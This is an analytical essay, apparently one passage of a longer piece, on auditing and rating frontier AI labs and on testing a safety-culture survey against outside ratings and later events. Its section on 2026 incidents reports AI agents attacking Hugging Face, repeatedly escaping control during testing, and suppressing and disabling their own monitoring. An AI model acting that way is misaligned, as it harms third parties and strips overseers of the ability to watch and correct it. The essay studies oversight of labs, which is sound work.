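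Outsiders could settle many of these doubts if labs gave them more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent experts use non-public information to verify a lab's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Under this proposal, auditors could examine the inner workings of models, training records, records of how the lab allocates computing power, and governance records, and could interview staff.

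Brundage and colleagues say that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its results apply elsewhere, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Their paper has 48 authors, including people from SaferAI and METR, so some of the people who rate labs from public evidence also want something better than public evidence, although not every author endorses every claim.

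Access of this kind would help with several questions that watchdogs and raters have had to leave open:

| What outsiders can't tell | What an auditor could examine |
|---|---|
| Whether OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra risk tiers without publishing them | Dated internal assessments |
| Whether OpenAI's framework always meant what the company said it meant in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex | Drafts and messages from before the release |
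| How much of the computing power it promised OpenAI spent on controlling superintelligent AI | Records of how it allocated computing power |
| Whether a lab left bad results out of a model report | The full set of test results |
| Whether staff can object without harming their careers | Interviews, and what happened to people who objected |

How far to trust the answers would depend on the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice in AI, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to one system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits of frontier AI begin at AAL-1 and that the leading labs move up to AAL-2 soon. Only at AAL-4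 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

An auditor doesn't need the highest assurance level to tell whether a lab lacks a practice or just hasn't disclosed it. A lab has good reason to show the auditor any good practice it hasn't made public, so if it can't produce evidence of one, it probably doesn't have one. The auditor would mainly have to check that staff hadn't written the document just for the audit. It is much harder to find what a lab wants to hide, such as a retaliation case or a bad test result, and AAL-1 gives little protection against such concealment.

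Access doesn't make the underlying tests any better. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make test results useful now that leading companies have promised evaluators access. One difficulty is that a model may behave differently outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific test settings. An auditor could confirm that a lab ran a test properly and still not know whether the model was safe.

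Auditors also depend on the labs, whereas Stein-Perlman could rate a company from its website without anyone's permission. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies, and possible conflicts of interest. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to whoever ran them and, where possible, to their funders. Companies ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The outside evaluators were few, worked for several developers, and in some cases took money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose such ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want to explore ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company under audit.

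Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already allowed this kind of access. They gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). But METR acknowledged that the published version left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Other arrangements include an exit clause that lets a company keep bad findings from the public, so readers learn only that a review took place. Such a clause may persuade more labs to take part, but it also means readers can't tell a lab that did badly from one that left for some other reason. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all failed the latest AI Safety Index, were not among the four labs that gave METR access.

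*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that both the company and the body that oversees the verifiers get the full report, including the confidential parts. The public would get a formal statement that must cover the evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations. Raters could then rely less on guesses about what a lab's silence means, provided that every lab's statement covered the same topics.

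### Do ratings change what labs do?

The Future of Life Institute says it publishes the AI Safety Index partly to create "reputational pressure" that counterbalances competition between companies. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously, and that four of the five American companies, all except Meta, now answered the questionnaire. By July 2026 Meta was answering and xAI had stopped, so the number was still four. This is evidence that the index affects what some companies tell the institute, but not that it makes them more careful.

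The record on conduct is less encouraging. The institute had published three editions of its index before it reported that four labs had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Ratings may still have had an effect, since the labs might have retreated further or sooner without them. All the leading labs are rated, so there is no similar group of unrated labs for comparison.

The best available evidence is on a related question: whether companies act on what outside evaluators find in their models. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were problems with an identifiable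 model or developer that might be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of those met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

For 154 of those 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a particular fix, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

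Companies responded publicly and specifically to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. The other 86% could include problems that companies fixed quietly, or whose fixes they announced without crediting the evaluator. Companies may also have kept some fixes private because describing them would help an attacker. The 14% is therefore closer to a minimum for how often companies acted, and the true share could be much higher. The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses.

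The study also didn't look at ratings, so its results may not apply to them. Ratings may prompt even fewer changes, because a C- for governance gives a company nothing as definite to fix as a flaw an evaluator finds in a model's safeguards. But a rating publicly compares a company with its rivals, which may embarrass executives more than a technical report about one model.

Ratings can change what labs publish. G42 came third among the twelve labs SaferAI rated, with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write. Labs can also respond to a rating by adding missing topics to a document, which takes much less effort than changing how their engineers work. Researchers could test for this by tracking the same items over several editions and comparing those a lab can satisfy by writing something with those that require spending money or delaying a release. If scores rose only on the first group,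 labs would probably be responding to the ratings mainly by changing their documents.

Writing a plan can still affect a lab's conduct. "It was a big step for many of these companies to write their plans," Campos told Semafor. A lab has to decide who has the authority to stop a release before it can write that down. Employees can later point to the text when a manager ignores it.

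## What the small trackers add as validation criteria

Suppose a researcher has surveyed the staff of several labs about safety culture and wants to know whether her survey works. The outside ratings are public, so she compares her results with them. The comparison is a fair test only if four things are true:

1. The ratings reflect conduct that safety culture influences.
2. Another rater would have given the labs similar scores.
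3. The ratings rest on evidence that the survey didn't use.
4. There are enough labs, and enough change over time, to show a relation if one exists.

Researchers usually want a validation criterion to be relevant, reliable and free from contamination. It also has to cover enough labs to distinguish a good survey from a bad one.

### Whether culture affects what raters score

The ratings may mostly reflect something other than what they are meant to measure, such as money. Krishan (2026) points out in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the top four labs in the July 2026 AI Safety Index are American companies with closed models, while Mistral and the Chinese labs, which release their models openly, are near the bottom. Mistral said that the index's framework doesn't suit how it develops AI, according to AFP's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.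 Max Tegmark, whose institute runs the index, told Krishan that he wouldn't speculate on whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are the richest and have been at it longest.

Nationality and closed models can't be the whole explanation, because xAI is American and has closed models, yet it scored close to DeepSeek. Wealth is harder to rule out. A rich lab can afford to hire a large safety team and keep its staff content, so the survey and the ratings could agree even if neither measures safety culture.

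The best reply is to use only the items that require a lab to give something up, such as by delaying a release until its tests are finished. Someone inside the lab has to persuade others to accept that, and the lab's culture should affect whether they succeed.

Choosing items this way requires a rating that publishes a score for each item. The index doesn't, and its governance grade merges a lab's whistleblowing record with its legal structure. SaferAI and Wang and colleagues give a mark and a source for every item, so the researcher could, for example, drop the items on watermarks and keep the one on whether a company gives its trust and safety team any power. She would have to choose before seeing which items agree with her survey, because with 65 to pick from, some would agree by luck.

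### Whether another rater would agree

Two of Wang's co-authors scored separately and gave different marks a quarter of the time. SaferAI's ranking of five labs has a correlation of only 0.70 with the index's ranking. AI Lab Watch has no figure for agreement between scorers because one person did all the scoring.

Averaging several raters reduces this noise. If one rater's scores have reliability $R$, the average of $k$ raters has

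$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

In the sales test example, using three managers instead of one would raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.75 and the observed correlation from 0.38 to 0.46.

The formula assumes that the raters make different mistakes. Raters of AI labs read the same documents, so if a lab publishes a good policy and ignores it, they may all give the lab credit, and averaging their scores won't remove the error.

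Small trackers can help here because they have different priorities. Stein-Perlman gave 21% of the weight in his ratings to models that fake good behaviour, the Future of Life Institute includes military work and privacy, and The Midas Project started from what the labs had promised. If a survey agreed with all three, the agreement would be less likely to depend on one rater's idea of which dangers matter. Adding a rating from outside the AI safety world, such as one by an insurer, would be better still, but the ratings compared so far include none.

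### Whether the evidence is separate

The items closest to safety culture are also the most likely to share evidence with a culture measure. The index's reviewers judged reporting culture partly from past complaints, and a culture measure based on behavioural signs might count the same complaints. The two would then agree about Google DeepMind because both relied on the same news stories.

Research in other industries suggests how much a shared source can matter. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) summarises three reviews that pooled many earlier studies. Culture surveys correlated at -0.22 to -0.39 with accidents and injuries, and at 0.43 to 0.61 with employees' own reports of how safely they worked. Part of this difference is probably because accidents have many causes besides culture. But employees who like the company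 may also answer questions about both its culture and their own safety favourably, which raises the second set of correlations.

Staff can also read the ratings. People who know that their lab came first in the index may rate its culture more highly, and people at a lab that failed may start to doubt their lab's culture.

The researcher can avoid most of this by surveying staff first and comparing the results only with what happens afterwards. Even then, a later rating isn't safe to use, because a rater who remembers a 2026 scandal may mark the lab down in 2027, and the same scandal will have lowered the survey results. Commitment trackers record dated events that don't depend on anyone's memory, such as whether a lab published a document by a 2027 deadline.

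### Whether there are enough labs

In a hypothetical example, sixteen labs, as many as first signed the Seoul commitments, make the same promise. A survey finds that eight have a strong safety culture and eight a weak one. Seven of the strong eight keep the promise, and three of the weak eight do. The survey's ratings therefore seem to predict whether a lab will keep the promise.

If the survey were worthless, the label "strong" would have fallen on eight labs at random. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight labs from sixteen. In 720 of them exactly seven of the ten labs that kept the promise get the label, and in 45 of them eight do:

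$$\frac{\binom{10}{7}\binom{6}{1} + \binom{10}{8}\binom{6}{0}}{\binom{16}{8}} = \frac{720 + 45}{12870} \approx 0.059$$

In a one-sided exact test, chance would therefore produce a gap this large in the survey's favour about 6% of the time, which just misses the 5% level that researchers usually require. The split is reversed in the Seoul result, with six companies that met the commitments and ten that didn't. If a survey had put five of those six among its eight strong labs, the probability would again be about 6%.

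Even if labs with a strong culture really kept such promises seven times in eight, and the others three times in eight, a study of sixteen labs would reach significance at the 5% level less than half the time. With only the five labs that AI Lab Watch, the Seoul tracker, SaferAI and both indexes all cover, a single promise can never reach that level. If the survey rated two of the five labs as strong and exactly those two kept the promise, that perfect prediction would still happen by chance one time in ten.

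An obvious remedy is to follow more than one promise. If the sixteen labs divided in the same way on a second, unrelated promise, chance would produce both results only about 0.5% of the time. If every lab that kept the first promise also kept the second, the second would add no information and the figure would still be 6%. Real promises are partly related, so the figure would fall somewhere between the two.

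Trackers are better suited to this than an index, which produces one set of grades every six months and may change its items and reviewers in between. But an event is useful only if the labs differ on it. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the index, told Krishan that Anthropic had promised to pause on its own and now promises only to consider it if competitors do the same. She said that OpenAI had attached similar conditions and that Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped their pledges entirely. Because all four labs retreated, their pledges to pause can't be used to test whether a survey predicts which labs will retreat. A survey could try to predict which labs would add conditions and which would drop the pledge, but a random split of the four into two pairs would be right one time in six.

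Including smaller signatories could make the same event useful. METR had found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, and the other four belong to G42, Magic, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which the index doesn't cover. If those four had kept their conditions, a survey would have only a 1 in 70 chance of sorting all eight labs correctly by luck. However, a promise to halt is easy to keep when a lab's models are nowhere near the point of halting, so the researcher would also need to record how close each lab was.

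She would need the labs' cooperation too. Tegmark told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about its questionnaire without a reply. A lab that won't answer a questionnaire is unlikely to let an outsider survey its staff. If only the better-rated labs take part, they may be too similar for her to detect any relation.

Small trackers also tend to stop, and neither AI Lab Watch nor the Seoul tracker has a current score to compare with a 2026 survey. An institution with paid staff is more likely to publish next year. Scores go out of date, but a record of a past event, such as xAI missing its own deadline in 2025, stays accurate even if nobody maintains the tracker.

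### Sixty-three nuclear plants

Nuclear power had the data that AI lacks. Between June and August 2010, Morrow and colleagues surveyed workers at 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of those operating. They invited 6,333 people and kept 2,876 usable responses, an average of 46 per site. Workers rated their agreement with 60 statements, such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", on a scale of one to seven. Morrow and colleagues averaged the answers into one score for each site.

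They then compared the scores with 11 measures of the sites' performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The measures came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own body, which also owned the survey data. In the table, a negative correlation means that sites with better survey scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

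| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | -0.37* | -0.27* |
| Concerns that people took to the regulator | -0.21 | -0.36* |
| Inspection findings linked to wider weaknesses, such as poor work practices | -0.39* | -0.20 |
| Findings about human performance | -0.28* | -0.12 |
| Findings about spotting and fixing problems | -0.37* | -0.27* |
| Unresolved patterns in those findings | -0.23 | -0.26* |
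| Level of extra oversight by the regulator | -0.23 | -0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | -0.27* | -0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | -0.36* | -0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | -0.11 | -0.31* |
| Workplace injuries | 0.01 | -0.25 |

Six of the 11 correlations passed in 2010 and seven in 2011. Chance alone would produce about one pass in 22, although the 22 tests aren't fully separate because some of the measures overlap. The correlations that passed range from -0.26 to -0.45, so the survey scores account for about 7% to 20% of the variation between sites.

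The results for 2011 are the better test, because workers answered in the summer of 2010 and couldn't have known about shutdowns the following year. They did know about any emergency shutdown in the spring of 2010, which may have affected their answers. But sites with trouble in one year often have trouble in the next, and these correlations don't adjust for that. A site with ageing equipment might have both more shutdowns and more pessimistic workers. Morrow and colleagues say that their method can't show that culture caused anything, and that they don't know whether the results apply to other industries.

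Sixteen labs would not be enough to detect a relation of this strength. To pass the usual two-sided 5% test, a correlation has to be at least 0.25 with 63 sites, 0.50 with 16 labs and 0.88 with five. The strongest correlation in the table is 0.45. Morrow and colleagues describe an earlier study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations that had the same difficulty. Its correlations with accident rates were in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

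The choice of event matters too. Workplace injuries, the outcome people usually associate with safety, were the only measure that the overall survey score didn't predict in either year. Slips and falls may have little to do with how a site looks after its reactor. Similarly, a count of offensive chatbot answers might be a poor guide to whether anyone at an AI lab would delay a dangerous release.

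Some questions also worked better than others. One of the survey's nine groups of statements concerned personal responsibility ("It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns"). That group averaged 6.54 out of seven and predicted very little, because nearly everyone agrees with such statements. The statements on whether colleagues question things and report problems promptly were better predictors, with correlations of -0.41 in 2010 and -0.48 in 2011 with the number of concerns taken to the regulator. A survey of lab staff should therefore ask more about what happens at the lab than about what respondents believe.

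Testing all nine groups at once is misleading when there are few labs. When Morrow and colleagues did this, the groups accounted for 24% of the variation in emergency shutdowns in 2010, but only 12% after correcting for the number of groups. Random numbers in place of the nine groups would still account for an average of about 15% of the variation among 63 sites and 60% among 16 labs.

### The incidents of 2026 as a test

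OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI has since told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint as reported in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have also said that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. OpenAI's spokesperson said that every major lab had identified the problem, but NPR names no incident at Google. Google may have had none, failed to notice them, or kept them private, or NPR may have left them out.

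The grades in the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index predate the attack. The three labs that NPR names ranked first, second and fourth out of nine. Only four of the 84 ways to choose three labs from nine take all three from the top four, so someone using a naive test would conclude, at the 5% level, that better-rated labs have more incidents and that the index's ranking is reversed.

That conclusion would be wrong, or at least premature, because the labs didn't have equal chances of an incident. A lab whose agents aren't capable of breaking into another company can't have this kind of incident, however careless it is. Nuclear regulators allow for exposure by counting emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. Press reports of the lawsuit give no comparable figure for OpenAI. As a hypothetical example, if one lab ran its agents for two million hours and lost control 80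 times, and another ran them for 50,000 hours and lost control five times, the first would have 16 times as many incidents but a lower rate, at four per 100,000 hours compared with ten.

Careful testing can add to the risk. In the same edition of the index, OpenAI got the top grade for risk assessment, partly because it ran a broader set of tests than the other labs. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so the testing that helped raise OpenAI's grade also gave its agents a chance to escape.

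The labs also didn't disclose equally. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 is higher than both the number it had made public and the number outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate attacks. Other labs may have had similar numbers but no attorney general asking for them. A lab that monitors its agents badly will also find fewer incidents to report.

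If exposure and disclosure can explain every incident at a highly rated lab, then no incident would count against a rating. A better test is whether the raters had given the lab low marks on the items closest to what went wrong.

On the whole, the trackers had flagged the relevant weaknesses before OpenAI announced the attack. In early July, two weeks before the announcement, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using models internally before broad internal use. It gave OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, a domain that includes how a lab monitors and controls its own models. A year earlier, AI Lab Watch had scored OpenAI 2%, Anthropic 3% and Meta 2% on preparing for models that scheme. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found that agents used inside the company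 could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

This supports rating labs on separate items, since OpenAI's second place overall didn't reveal the weakness. But it is a small success, because every lab scored low. None got more than 8% from Stein-Perlman on scheming or more than a D+ from the institute on existential safety. The incidents suggest that the low marks were deserved, but they don't show that the raters could have picked out the labs most likely to have trouble.

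California's lawsuit of 16 November goes further and blames culture directly. According to the Los Angeles Times, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack the predictable result of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Someone whose survey rated OpenAI's culture poorly might want to cite this as confirmation.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI would be weak confirmation. No court has ruled on the allegations, and the claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, so the state could win without a judge deciding anything about OpenAI's culture. Prosecutors also choose whom to sue, and OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, so the absence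 of a case against Anthropic may only mean that his office hasn't finished examining it.

Bonta was also reasoning backwards from the incident. Morrow and colleagues mention that investigators partly blamed safety culture for the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 and the Fukushima accident in 2011. The investigators may have been right each time, but nobody investigates a refinery that has the same habits and hasn't had an explosion, so a list of such findings can't show how often a bad culture leads to an accident.

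Two narrower claims in NPR's report would be more useful. The state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, and OpenAI admitted after the attack that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. A survey in the spring of 2026 could have asked staff at several labs whether their company acts when its researchers say a safeguard is needed. If OpenAI had scored worse than the others, its admission would be evidence that the survey was valid. A survey at OpenAI now can't provide that evidence, because everyone there has read about the attack and staff are likely to be careful about what they write while the company is being sued. Internal messages released at a trial could still help by showing what staff said before July.

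### A design that could work

The researcher should finish the culture measure first and then use it to predict events that haven't happened yet. One way of doing this would be:

1. Write the questions and the scoring rules, survey the labs, and leave the results with a third party who records the date. Don't adjust the questions to match any existing rating.
2. Before the results come in, publish a list of events to predict over the next two years, with the evidence that will settle each one.
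3. For every lab and event, turn the survey result into a probability. Make a second set of forecasts without the survey, from the lab's revenue and its latest grade in the index.
4. Have two people who haven't seen the survey results record what happened, separately, as kept, late, withdrawn or not shown.
5. Compare the errors of the two sets of forecasts.

The second set of forecasts tests the objection that a lab's wealth explains both its culture score and its conduct. If it does, forecasts based on wealth will do just as well as those based on the survey, and the survey adds nothing.

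A simple way to measure the error is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a kept promise as 1 and a missed one as 0. Suppose the forecast without the survey gives a lab a 70% chance of publishing its test results on time, and the survey lowers this to 40%. If the lab is late, the errors are

$$(0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.49 \qquad (0.4 - 0)^2 = 0.16$$

and the survey has helped. If the lab publishes on time, the errors are 0.09 and 0.36, and the survey has made the forecast worse.

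Several kinds of event are already suitable, though each has a drawback:

| Event | Labs | Evidence | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab publishes its test results on the day it releases a frontier model | Every lab that releases one | The dated model report | Some labs release far more models than others |
| A Seoul signatory without a safety framework publishes one | Eight of the twenty, at the end of 2025 | The dated document | Several are far from the frontier |
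| A lab names an outside auditor and sets up an independent board committee | The six that signed the White House accord | Company announcements | A lab can name an auditor and then ignore it |
| A lab weakens or withdraws a promise to halt | Labs whose frameworks still contain one | Saved copies of the framework | Four of the best-known labs have already done it |

The researcher would avoid events the law already requires of every lab, because if all the labs comply there is no difference between them to predict. She would count losses of control only if the labs also reported how many hours their agents had run.

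Following more events helps up to a point. If $L$ labs each have $m$ events, and the outcomes at one lab have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the data are worth about as much as

$$\frac{Lm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. Sixteen labs with six events each give 96 outcomes. If $\rho$ is 0.3, they are worth about 38, enough to detect a correlation of roughly 0.32, which is in the range that Morrow and colleagues found at nuclear sites. However many events she added, sixteen labs could never be worth more than 53 observations, and five labs never more than 17. Persuading Cohere or Naver to take part would therefore do more for the study than adding another dozen promises by Anthropic and OpenAI.

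Someone would also have to keep the records for two years, and the small trackers' history suggests this step is the most likely to fail. The researcher could reduce the risk by paying two groups to record the same events and by saving a copy of every document on the day it appears. If one group gave up, the other's records would still settle the forecasts, and she would know how often the two had agreed while both were working.
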